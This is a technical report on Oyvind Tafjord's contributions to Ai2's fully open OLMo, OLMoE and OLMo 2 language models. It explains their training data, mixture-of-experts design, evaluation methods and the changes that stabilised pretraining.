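# Oyvind Tafjord's work on OLMoE and OLMo 2, the fully open language models of the Allen Institute for AI

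## Tafjord's part in the OLMo project, and its models before September 2024

OLMo (Open Language Model) is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle. Ai2 launched the family in February 2024, added OLMoE that September, and began releasing OLMo 2 in November. It publishes each model with its training data and code.

Oyvind Tafjord is an author of the papers on all three. According to his staff page, Ai2's *Oyvind Tafjord*, he took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Princeton in 1999 and was chief architect of Wolfram|Alpha, a website that computes answers to typed questions, before he joined Ai2 as a research scientist. There he belonged to the Aristo team, which worked on machines that reason about scientific knowledge. A profile on a site for conference talks, Underline's *Oyvind Tafjord*, also lists evaluation and reproducibility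 among his subjects. By October 2025 he had moved to Google DeepMind, where Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) wrote *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, on steering a model by adding new words to its vocabulary.

### Open-weight and fully open models

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, but the developer keeps the training data and the full recipe private. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and recipe, and usually with logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

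Ai2 argues for fully open models on scientific grounds. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the OLMo 2 paper, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) argue that open weights are only the end product of a long pipeline, and that many research questions concern its earlier parts. A researcher has to search the training data to find out whether a model memorised a passage or composed it, and needs checkpoints to see when an ability appears during training. Ai2's launch post, *OLMo* (2024), adds the question of how particular subsets of the data affect what a model can do. In *OLMo*, the paper on the first model, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released enough for an outsider to reconstruct the contents and order of every training batch. Tafjord co-authored both papers, so he made this argument as a member of the team.

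Openness also helps people who want to misuse a model, and Groeneveld and colleagues considered this when they chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. They judged the risk low because OLMo was a scientific artifact that nobody had adapted as a chatbot, and because comparable models were already available on permissive terms. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the instruction-following version in the same release. The second holds only while OLMo is no more capable than the models others already give away, so it needs reassessing with each stronger model.

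Full openness also hurts quality. In an interview with Interconnects, the newsletter of their colleague Nathan Lambert, OLMo's data leads Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini described preparing data for release as a drain on their time. They also said that companies often offer to sell Ai2 data but refuse when they hear that Ai2 would publish it. A fully open team therefore has less data to choose from than a closed one.

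### How training works, and how it goes wrong

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

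Training lowers the loss in small steps. After each batch of text (about 4 million tokens for the first OLMo), the training program computes the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The program then shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount controlled by a setting called the learning rate. The gradient norm is the gradient's length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It indicates how large a correction the step requires. Sudden jumps in the norm often come shortly before a loss spike, a sharp rise in the loss that can harm or end a run.

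The usual estimate of the computation in a run is

FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where FLOPs are arithmetic operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) and 2.46 trillion tokens, this gives about 1.0 × 10²³.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, which answers requests. In post-training, the first OLMo learned to imitate example answers and then learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

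### The first OLMo, February 2024

The first release included a 1B model trained on 2 trillion tokens and a 7B model trained on 2.46 trillion, both from Dolma, a collection that Ai2 had assembled. About four fifths of Dolma was web pages; code, Reddit posts, research papers, books and Wikipedia made up the rest. Groeneveld and colleagues trained one version of the 7B model on a cluster with AMD chips and another on a cluster with Nvidia chips, to check that their code worked on both. After 2 trillion tokens the two versions scored almost the same.

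On eight tests of common sense and elementary science, the 7B model averaged 69.3, close to Llama 2 7B at 70.5 and well above Pythia 6.9B, an earlier model with open data, at 63.0. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects, the base model scored 28.3, slightly above the roughly 25 expected from guessing among four options.

After instruction tuning, the same model scored 47.3. Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so the base model had probably already learned a good deal that it could not yet express as exam answers, although the tuning data may also have taught it something. Llama 2 7B with the same kind of tuning reached 50.4. Groeneveld and colleagues suspected that leaked test questions explained part of the difference, since Llama 2's developers had reported MMLU material in their training data. Outsiders can search Dolma for such leaks, but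 not Llama's data.

Accuracy on many of the tests rose sharply when the team lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 1,000 steps of the run, a finding that mattered later.

### OLMo-0424 and the failed 70B run

In April 2024 Ai2 released a new 7B model, first called OLMo 1.7–7B and later OLMo-0424. It could take in 4,096 tokens at once, twice as many as before. Most of the work had gone into the data, according to Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024). A filter for near-duplicates removed 48% of the tokens in Dolma's main web portion, a classifier screened documents for quality, and the team added more code, mathematics and specialist text.

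Training now had two stages. The team first trained the model on 2 trillion tokens of the general mix, stopping while the learning rate was still high. They then trained it on 50 billion tokens of selected text while reducing the learning rate to zero. The selection left out the main web crawl. It included all the available Wikipedia text, mathematical web pages and Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers.

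Ai2 announced an MMLU score of 52, a gain of 24 points. Walsh and colleagues later measured both 7B models with the same procedure and found a slightly larger gain. They estimated that each model took about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

| Test | OLMo 7B (February 2024) | OLMo-0424 7B (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 28.3 | 54.3 |
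| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 46.4 | 66.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 64.1 | 58.8 |
| Average of ten tests | 38.3 | 50.7 |

Ai2 had set out to raise the model's MMLU score in particular. The largest gains came on exam-like questions and arithmetic, while recall of trivia got worse. Flan may have helped simply by making the model familiar with exam-like questions.

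The training run had problems that the scores did not show. Walsh and colleagues describe frequent loss spikes, even more frequent spikes in the gradient norm, and a slow rise in the norm over the whole run. The 7B model finished training despite these problems. Larger models spiked more often, and the spikes and rising norm eventually made them diverge, meaning that their loss stopped falling and training failed.

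Ai2 had already met this problem at full scale. Its April announcement still mentioned an upcoming 70B model, but a 70B run early in 2024 failed. Dirk Groeneveld, who led pretraining, told Interconnects that it stalled after about 1.3 or 1.4 trillion tokens. The team tried fixes including a lower learning rate and larger batches, but each time the run got a little further and then blew up again once the gradient norm reached 0.4. "We were the training team that couldn't train at all," Groeneveld recalled. The recipe for the first 7B model shrank gradients only when their norm exceeded 1.0, so a limit of that kind would not have caught the problem.

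The 7B model showed milder forms of both symptoms, so the team could afford to use it to look for remedies, which then went into OLMo 2. Ai2 did not publish the 70B checkpoints at the time; "fully open" describes only the models it chooses to release. Groeneveld said that he would like to release failed runs, but that more urgent work always takes priority over converting and documenting them.

### Tafjord's role and his work on measurement

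Tafjord's role is documented most clearly for the first OLMo, where Groeneveld and colleagues name him among eleven contributors to the "evaluation suite and tooling". The team used these tools to test the model every 1,000 steps, or roughly every 4 billion tokens, and chose its architecture, learning-rate schedule and data mixture based on the results. OLMo 7B had the best average of seven models on six additional tests, but scores on those tests had fluctuated during training, and Groeneveld and colleagues warn readers not to rely on them.

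Tafjord is a core contributor to OLMo 2, a label that Walsh and colleagues reserve for people who did sustained work critical to the project. They list him under both base-model and instruct-model development. Yuling Gu, his co-author on a standard for evaluation, is the only other person in both lists. That fits a role in evaluation, which both stages need, but the paper does not break the work down further. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) lists him as an author, and its table of contents has no section on individual contributions. This report therefore credits the design choices and results of OLMoE and OLMo 2 to their teams.

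Tafjord worked on benchmarks before OLMo. In 2018 Peter Clark and six co-authors, including Tafjord, published the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, split into an easy part and a challenge part. Ai2 has used ARC to test every OLMo generation.

A fixed evaluation procedure also matters for ARC scores. Groeneveld and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and reported 48.5 on the challenge part for both OLMo 7B and Llama 2 7B. Later evaluations of the same two models included worked examples in the prompt and found a gap of almost eight points. OLMo 7B scored 46.4 in the tests by Walsh and colleagues, and Llama 2 7B scored 54.2 in those by Muennighoff and colleagues. Comparing these two scores is reasonable because the later papers report identical figures for other models, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

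Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *OLMES*, proposed a documented open standard to deal with this. It fixes the prompts and worked examples, and it has to handle two ways of posing a multiple-choice question:

- In the completion format, the model does not see a list of options. The evaluation program computes how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, and picks the most probable. Long answers are at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the total probability, so evaluators usually correct for length or for how likely the answer is without the question. Groeneveld and colleagues had chosen a different correction for different tests.
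- In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters and the model has to give the right letter. That is how people take exams, but a weak model may favour the right answer and still fail to connect it with its letter.

Walsh and colleagues, following Gu and colleagues, use the completion format for small models because it is more informative at that size. In one experiment, a 1B model scored 35.2 on MMLU in this format after only 100 billion tokens. OLMo 7B, with seven times the parameters and about 25 times the training text, had scored 28.3 when it had to choose a letter. The two models were trained on different data, but a reader who didn't know the formats differed would wrongly conclude that the 1B model was stronger.

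Good measurements of small models can guide decisions about large ones. A scaling law is a curve fitted to results from models of increasing size, which a team extends to estimate how a bigger model would do. Groeneveld told Interconnects that the routine is to train several sizes with one design, plot the results, repeat with another design, then overlay the graphs and hope that the lines do not cross. Bhagia and colleagues, with Tafjord as fifth author, applied the idea to test scores in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), using a series of small models they call a ladder. Walsh and colleagues describe the work as an efficient way to estimate performance on tasks, and cite it as a companion project to OLMo 2. Tafjord also co-wrote *DataDecide* (2025; listed in ML Anthology's bibliography *Tafjord, Oyvind*), which uses small experiments to predict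 which pretraining data will work best for a larger model.

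## OLMoE, September 2024: a fully open mixture-of-experts model

In September 2024 Ai2 released OLMoE-1B-7B. Unlike the OLMo models, it is a mixture-of-experts model (MoE), in which each layer stores many small networks and uses only a few of them for any one token. Niklas Muennighoff proposed and led the project, with co-authors at Ai2, Contextual AI, the University of Washington and Princeton. Several companies had already published the weights of MoEs, but said little about their data or training recipes. The one earlier attempt at a fully open MoE, OpenMoE, scored 27.4 on MMLU, barely above guessing.

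### How the model processes a token

OLMoE is a transformer, like the earlier OLMo models. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through 16 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. In a dense model the feed-forward part is one large network that processes every token. OLMoE has 64 small networks there, the experts, and handles a token in four steps:

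1. The router, a single matrix that training adjusts along with the rest of the model, computes a score for each of the 64 experts from the token's vector.
2. A softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. The eight experts with the highest probabilities process the vector. The other 56 do nothing for this token.
4. The layer multiplies each of the eight outputs by its expert's probability and adds up the results.

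As a formula,

MoE(*x*) = Σ *pᵢ*(*x*) · *Eᵢ*(*x*), summed over the eight experts with the highest *pᵢ*(*x*),

where *x* is the token's vector, *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *pᵢ*(*x*) is its probability. The eight weights add up to less than 1, because the softmax also gives some probability to the unused experts. The router chooses afresh for every token and in every layer, so a long text as a whole uses all the experts.

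The model has 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for any one token. The other 5.6 billion are in the 56 idle experts in each layer, so all the experts together hold about 6.4 billion parameters, and the parts that every token uses, such as attention, hold about 0.5 billion. The team trained the model on 5.13 trillion tokens. Training took about 4.0 × 10²² FLOPs by the usual formula, counting only active parameters, which is two fifths of the estimate for either of the earlier 7B models.

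### The pretraining data

The data mix contained 4.06 trillion tokens, and the team trained on it for about 1.3 passes. DCLM-Baseline, a quality-filtered set of web pages from another research project, made up 95% of the mix. The rest was 101 billion tokens of code, 78 billion of scientific papers, 25 billion of mathematics, and 3.7 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The team filtered out documents with long repeated sequences. Over the last 100 billion tokens of training, they lowered the learning rate to zero using the same mix, reshuffled, whereas OLMo-0424 had used selected text for this stage.

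Muennighoff and colleagues compared this mix with Dolma 1.7, the collection behind the previous OLMo models, in otherwise identical runs. The new mix did better on all three tests they show, most clearly on MMLU. They point out that DCLM's developers had chosen their filters by looking at MMLU and similar tests, so some of this advantage came from those choices. Adding Reddit posts or Flan, which had been part of OLMo-0424's second stage, did not consistently improve results. Ai2 later reused the mix for OLMo 2.

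### Three times fewer tokens, half the time

To measure the benefit of the MoE design, the team trained a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and an MoE with 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion in total. Each model trained on 130 billion tokens using 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The MoE's experts were each an eighth as wide as the dense model's feed-forward network, so eight of them required the same computation per token as that network.

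The MoE reached the dense model's final quality after about a third of the tokens, but it trained more slowly, at 23,600 tokens per second per chip against 37,500. It needed about 4.0 hours to process those 43 billion tokens, while the full dense run took about 7.5 hours, so the MoE reached the same quality about 1.9 times as fast.

Muennighoff and colleagues blamed the lost speed on the memory overhead of the stored parameters and expected that better software could recover some of it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), an Ai2 report on its newer training software, explains that training slows because the software has to store, synchronise and update every parameter, including those of experts that a given token never uses. Ai2's method for dense models also spread each layer's weights over many chips and gathered them all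 before each small batch. This is less efficient for an MoE because each token uses only a minority of the gathered weights, rather than all of them as in a dense model.

In tests on a small eight-layer model, Tao and colleagues found that this older method slowed down as they added experts, although the computation per token hardly changed. Their replacement, which leaves each expert on its chip and sends the tokens there, kept most of the dense model's speed. The tests used random routing, which spreads tokens evenly, so a real model would probably run somewhat slower.

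### How many experts, and whether to share one

An MoE designer can divide a layer's parameters into a few large experts or many small ones. Smaller experts allow more combinations for the same total and active parameters. A layer with 8 experts, 1 of them active, has 8 possible choices for each token. Splitting each expert into four gives 32 experts with 4 active, and 35,960 possible combinations. Splitting each into eight gives 64 experts with 8 active, and about 4.4 billion combinations.

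Going from 8 experts to 32 improved HellaSwag and MMLU by around 10% after 130 billion tokens. Going from 32 to 64 added only 1–2%, and the team settled on 64. A published scaling law gave 256 as the best number of experts for this amount of computation, but it assumed a much shorter training run for a model of this size. In a selection of MoEs compiled by Tao and colleagues, 15 of the 16 that came after OLMoE have at least 128 experts per layer, though most of these models are also far larger.

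Muennighoff and colleagues also tested a shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts the router picks. The idea, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is that the shared expert learns what all text has in common and leaves the others free to specialise. The team compared a model with 4 of 32 experts active to one with 3 of 31 active plus a shared expert. The model with the shared expert did slightly worse, so they left it out. They suggested that sharing removes too much flexibility, since it cuts the possible combinations of experts from 35,960 to 4,495.

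Their own granularity results make that explanation doubtful. Going from 32 to 64 experts multiplied the number of combinations by more than 100,000 but hardly improved the scores, so losing seven eighths of the combinations should not matter much.

Later evidence mostly favours sharing:

- In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), models with shared experts clearly outperformed models without them, while the exact proportion of shared experts mattered little near the best value.
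- *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) describes a much smaller test, which trained MoEs to imitate one layer of a 70-million-parameter model. The share of the layer's behaviour that the imitation missed fell from 3.0% without a shared expert to 2.3% when half the neurons were shared.
- *Chain-of-Experts* (2025) gives a mixed result, from models trained only on mathematical questions. A shared expert helped on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but made little difference on two others.

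Twelve of the 16 later models selected by Tao and colleagues have at least one shared expert, and Ai2's newer design has one too. Tao and colleagues prove that adding the outputs of several shared experts is equivalent to using one wider shared expert. Their proof explains why Ai2 uses one instead of several, but does not show that one is better than none.

Shared experts also have drawbacks. According to *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), they dominate a layer's output, so the choice among the other experts affects the result less and the router explores less during training. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) similarly reports that the most important experts across different tasks tend to be the shared ones. OLMoE's decision not to use shared experts therefore looks defensible for a small model in 2024, but it rests on a single comparison with a close result,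 and most of the field chose to use them.

### Keeping the experts in use

OLMoE uses token choice, in which the router picks the best experts for each token. In the alternative, expert choice, the router picks a fixed number of tokens for each expert. This balances the work perfectly and ran about 20% faster in the team's experiment, at 29,400 tokens per second per chip against 24,400. Token choice still scored better on every test after the same number of training tokens, though that comparison does not account for expert choice's speed. A more basic problem is that expert choice needs the whole sequence to distribute the tokens, while a model generating text produces one token at a time.

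With token choice, however, nothing forces the router to use all the experts. Experts that receive tokens early improve, so the router sends them more. In a run without a countermeasure, the first layer's router initially sent every token to one expert and later began to use a second, while the rest took up memory and did almost nothing.

The usual remedy is the load balancing loss, an extra term that training minimises together with the prediction loss:

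*L*_LB = *N* × Σ *fᵢPᵢ*, summed over all *N* experts.

Here *fᵢ* is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* is the average probability the router gives that expert. A popular expert has a high *fᵢ*, so training can reduce this loss by moving probability away from that expert. With it, OLMoE's test runs predicted text better after only a few billion tokens.

The other extra term, the router z-loss, keeps the router's raw scores small. Very large scores can exceed the range of the low-precision numbers used in training and make the run unstable. For each token the z-loss takes the logarithm of Σ exp(*xⱼ*), where *xⱼ* are the scores for the experts, and squares it. It then averages over the batch. Without it, the team saw more loss spikes and worse scores. Computing it slowed training by about 2%. The full training objective was

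*L* = *L*_CE + 0.01 *L*_LB + 0.001 *L*_RZ,

where *L*_CE is the ordinary prediction loss and *L*_RZ the z-loss. Both weights came from earlier work, and the team did not try others.

Tao and colleagues later showed that the load balancing loss is a poor measure of balance. In their example, there are two experts and six tokens, and each token goes to the expert with the higher probability. For two tokens, the first expert has a probability of 1.0. For the other four, the second expert has 0.6 and the first has 0.4. The second expert therefore handles two thirds of the tokens, but its average probability is 2/5. The loss is 2 × (1/3 × 3/5 + 2/3 × 2/5) = 14/15, lower than the value of 1 for a perfectly even split. Training can therefore lower this loss by making the split less even.

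Something like this happened in one of Ai2's runs, a 48-layer MoE with 64 experts. With a weight of 0.05 on the load balancing loss, that loss fell by 12%, but the worst imbalance rose from 2.7 to 6.3 times the average load and the model became worse at predicting text. A second run from the same checkpoint, with a weight of 0.005, kept improving and stayed balanced. OLMoE's weight of 0.01 lies between the two, but it cannot be carried over directly because its effect depends on how the software averages the loss over layers and batches.

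Muennighoff and colleagues already disliked the loss for another reason: it forces the model to use all experts about equally, which could stop them from specialising. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) raises the same worry. It also shows that a strong model can have uneven routing. In some batches, one of the 32 experts in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b receives up to 20% of the load, compared with an even share of about 3%. DeepSeek has since adopted a method that mostly avoids the extra loss. After each batch, the software slightly raises the selection scores of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones. The weights on the experts' outputs still come from the original scores.

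OLMoE's developers dropped the load balancing loss for post-training; the average score was 57.7 without it and 57.1 with it. To check that the experts stayed in use, they measured this loss on the instruction data before and after the first stage of tuning, and it fell slightly, from 12.22 to 12.16. Given the findings of Tao and colleagues, that number alone would be weak evidence, but the team also plotted how many tokens each expert received and found little change.

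### Starting from a dense model

Upcycling turns a trained dense model into an MoE to save the compute of training one from scratch. The team took OLMo 1B after 2 trillion tokens, copied the feed-forward network in each layer to make eight experts, added a new router, and trained the result on 610 billion more tokens with two experts active. An MoE of the same design that started from random weights caught up with the upcycled model after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead at 600 billion.

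That is 25% of the dense model's training budget in tokens. The researchers who proposed upcycling had reported an advantage that lasted up to 120%, which here would be 2.4 trillion tokens, but they had used expert choice and a different kind of transformer. Muennighoff and colleagues also suspect that a 1B model trained for so long has settled into weights that suit a dense model and are hard for further training to change. They tried replacing half of the copied weights with random noise, but this version was still slightly behind the plain copy after 700 billion tokens.

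Upcycling's head start disappeared after 500 billion tokens, so it was of little use to OLMoE, which was to train for 5 trillion. Ai2 still trains its MoEs from scratch, but Tao and colleagues cite this experiment as the reason, so their decision is not independent evidence for the result. They also mention newer work in which partly resetting the copied experts gave better long-run results than plain copying. Upcycling may still take less compute for a short run from an existing checkpoint.

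In all these experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues varied one setting at a time and updated the base model as they went. They acknowledge that results from different experiments are therefore not comparable and that some might change under another configuration. For example, they tested the shared expert in a model with 32 experts and upcycling in one with 8, but the final model has 64. Short runs can also be misleading. In a test of two ways to set the initial weights, the difference became clear only after about 450 billion tokens, more than three times the length of the granularity comparison.

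### What the router learned

The team saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, so it could track how the router's choices changed during training. After 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the experts chosen for a given text matched those chosen at the end, compared with 12.5% for random choice. After 40% of pretraining, up to about 80% matched. The first layer's choices settled much more slowly than those of the other layers.

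The team next looked for pairs of experts that tend to process the same tokens, which would suggest that one of them is redundant, and found few. One such pair, in the eighth layer, had an overlap of 60%, and both experts processed connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore".

Experts also differed in the kinds of text they processed. One expert in the first layer received nearly all tokens from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers, whereas even routing would have sent it 12.5%. The load was much more even on general web text. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight MoE from the French company Mistral, showed almost no such differences. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect this is because Mistral made it by upcycling, which would mean that all its experts started out the same.

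Some experts specialised in particular words. In the eighth layer, one expert mostly handled non-Latin letters and symbols, one mostly family terms such as "daughter" and "husband", and one mostly place names. In later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the word the model was about to predict than on the word it had just processed.

A later study, *RouterInterp* (2026), describes the specialisation in MoEs as "superposed". According to the summary of its findings in *PMR* (2026), a single expert can respond to several unrelated features of the text, and several experts can share one feature, so specialisation is more complicated than one expert per subject. The word lists for OLMoE's experts are compatible with this because they show only the strongest associations.

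*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested how many experts OLMoE needs to give a factual answer. The right answer was among the model's ten most likely in 18% of cases with one active expert, 81% with three and 83% with four. Blocking a single important expert lowered a related score by more than 30%. The study attributes this fragility to OLMoE's lack of a shared expert, but it compares OLMoE with other organizations' models, which differ in many other ways.

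Post-training appears to leave the routing largely unchanged. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tracked individual neurons inside the experts on fixed texts across 43 OLMoE checkpoints. Its measurements before and after each stage of post-training were correlated at close to 1, which fits the small changes in expert load that OLMoE's developers had seen.

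### Scores, speed and memory

Tafjord's own contribution to OLMoE was in evaluation. According to a statement after the paper's conclusion, he and Yuling Gu ran the OLMES evaluations. These produced the main scores for the base model:

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2B | 1.2B | 38.2 | 43.5 | 67.3 |
| DCLM-1B | 1.4B | 1.4B | 48.5 | 57.6 | 75.1 |
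| **OLMoE-1B-7B** | 1.3B | 6.9B | 54.1 | 62.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen1.5-3B-14B (MoE) | 2.7B | about 14B | 62.4 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.7B | 6.7B | 46.2 | 54.2 | 78.9 |
| DCLM-7B | 6.9B | 6.9B | 64.4 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0B | 8.0B | 66.9 | 79.5 | 81.6 |

OLMoE had the best results of any model with fewer than 2 billion active parameters. It scored 16 points higher than Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, but that gap overstates what the MoE design contributed, because the two models had different training data and were tested with different question formats (multiple choice for OLMoE, completion for Llama). DCLM-1B is a fairer comparison because it is a dense model from the project that made most of OLMoE's training data, and its MMLU score uses the same format as OLMoE's. OLMoE leads DCLM-1B by 5.6 points.

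Comparing models by active parameters makes sense when speed matters. OLMoE needs between a seventh and a sixth of the computation per token of a 7B dense model. But running it requires keeping all 6.9 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At two bytes per parameter, that takes about 14 gigabytes, compared with less than 3 for a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters.

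For someone limited by memory, the relevant comparison is therefore with the 7B and 8B models. OLMoE beats Llama 2 7B, from 2023, but trails both DCLM-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by more than 10 points on MMLU. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that using so few parameters per token limits what the model can do.

The team then tuned the model on about 608,000 example answers and 60,800 pairs of better and worse answers. The instruct model averaged 57.7 over seven tests, the highest of the models compared and just ahead of the chat version of Qwen1.5-3B-14B at 57.3. Qwen was better at academic questions (58.9 against 51.9 on MMLU), arithmetic and code, while OLMoE was better at a set of hard reasoning tasks (37.0 against 21.3) and at following precise instructions (48.1 against 36.2). The two developers used different tuning data, so the averages are weak evidence of which base model was the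 better starting point.

### The January 2025 version

Four months later Ai2 released OLMoE-1B-7B-0125. The architecture and first-stage data stayed the same, but the last 100 billion tokens came from a selected mix the team had assembled for OLMo 2. About half of the mix was filtered web text, and the rest included Flan, mathematics and scientific papers. MMLU rose from 54.1 to 56.3, ARC-Challenge from 62.1 to 67.5, and the average of ten tests from 71.1 to 72.7. Scores on two common-sense tests fell slightly.

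Post-training changed more. Ai2's *OLMoE-1B-7B-0125-Instruct* (2025) lists three stages, following the Tülu 3 recipe: training on example answers, training on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. On a new set of twelve benchmarks, the instruct model's average rose from 39.8 to 49.8. Its score rose from 47.4 to 72.4 on arithmetic word problems and from 45.3 to 66.4 on instruction following.

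The largest gain was in safety tests, from 51.4 to 90.4, which accounts for about a third of the ten-point rise. The coding score barely changed on one test and fell on another. The base model had gained less than two points on its own tests, so most of the improvement probably came from the new post-training recipe.

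## OLMo 2, November 2024 to March 2025: stable pretraining and a second stage on selected data

Ai2 returned to dense models with OLMo 2, releasing versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters in November 2024 and one with 32 billion in March 2025. The 7B model trained on 4.05 trillion tokens in total, the 13B on 5.6 trillion and the 32B on 6.6 trillion. At least nine tenths of the computation went into pretraining, on the same data mix as OLMoE. The rest went into a second stage of training on selected text, which Walsh and colleagues call mid-training.

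The team wanted to eliminate the loss spikes and rising gradient norm that had kept OLMo-0424's recipe from working at larger sizes. When the new base models later proved weak at mathematics, the team used mid-training to fix that.

### Removing the causes of spikes

A spike may last only a few steps, so it is hard to see on a graph of a long run. Walsh and colleagues therefore defined a spike score, the percentage of values in a series that lie at least seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 values. They applied it mainly to the loss and the gradient norm. A score of 0.40 means that 4 in every 1,000 values were that far from the average. The tests below had different baselines, so a score can be compared only with the baseline from its own test.

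**Repeated text.** Batches that caused spikes often contained long repetitions of the same few tokens. The team removed every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times. The training program also detected such passages as it loaded the data and excluded them from the loss. In a test, this eliminated many but not all gradient spikes, and it did not reduce the slow rise in the norm. The same passage could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or stop causing one after the team reshuffled the data. Repetition therefore seems to trigger spikes in a model that is already vulnerable.

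**Initial weights.** Training starts from random weights. In OLMo-0424, the scale of a layer's initial output weights was 1/√(2*dl*), where *d* is the length of the model's vectors and *l* is the layer's number, so later layers started with smaller output weights. For a 7B model, the scale is about 0.011 in the first layer and 0.002 in the last. OLMo 2 instead starts every layer with random values centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

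The team first compared the two methods on untrained models. They fed in 50 documents and computed

λ = (1/*L*) log(‖*v′*‖ / ‖*v*‖),

where *L* is the number of layers, and *v* and *v′* are the average vectors at the first and last layers. A value near zero means that the vectors neither grow nor shrink much on their way through the model. The new method came closer to zero, both for these vectors and for the gradients. The team then trained a model that they had made unstable on purpose, mainly by shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero. The new initialisation eliminated the loss spikes and reduced the gradient's spike score from 0.40 to 0.03. It also made learning slightly slower, which the team made up for with other settings.

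**Normalisation.** The attention and feed-forward parts of a layer each add their output to the token's vector. Normalisation rescales vectors to keep their size under control. OLMo-0424 normalised the input to each part, while OLMo 2 normalises the output:

*h* = *x* + RMSNorm(Attention(*x*))

*h*_out = *h* + RMSNorm(MLP(*h*))

Here *x* is the vector that enters the layer and MLP is the feed-forward part. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor.

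OLMo 2 also applies RMSNorm to queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide how much each earlier token matters. This step, called QK-norm, keeps the results from growing so large that training diverges. Together, the two changes lowered the gradient's spike score from 0.108 to 0.069, but neither worked well alone. In OLMoE's tests, by contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues found that QK-norm alone improved stability and performance, although it slowed training by almost 10%.

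The two teams also disagree about the benefits of RMSNorm. Earlier OLMo models used normalisation without learned factors, partly because it was faster. Walsh and colleagues found no difference between this and RMSNorm, and chose RMSNorm as the safe, standard option. Muennighoff and colleagues found that RMSNorm gave better results and fewer gradient spikes, and accepted 15% slower training.

**Z-loss.** To predict a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, *Z*. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not stop the scores from drifting upwards. The z-loss prevents this drift by adding a small multiple of (log *Z*)² to the loss. OLMoE's router z-loss applies the same penalty to the router's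 scores.

Walsh and colleagues give two values for the weight of the z-loss term, 10⁻⁵ in their summary of the architecture and 10⁻⁴ in their discussion of stability. They adopted the z-loss because of earlier research, and their own experiment compares two software implementations of it. Both computed the same loss but slightly different gradients, probably because of rounding. The difference did not affect prediction or test scores, but the team still retrained from the point where the runs had separated.

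**AdamW's epsilon.** AdamW, the algorithm that updates the weights, moves each one by roughly

learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε),

where *m* is a running average of that weight's gradient and *v* is a running average of its square. The constant ε prevents division by zero, but it also shrinks the steps when gradients are small. If *m* and √*v* are both 10⁻⁶, an ε of 10⁻⁵ reduces the step to 9% of its full size, while an ε of 10⁻⁸ leaves it at 99%. OLMo 2 switched from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The gradient norm settled sooner and stayed lower, and the loss fell faster. OLMoE's developers made the same change and also saw a clear improvement.

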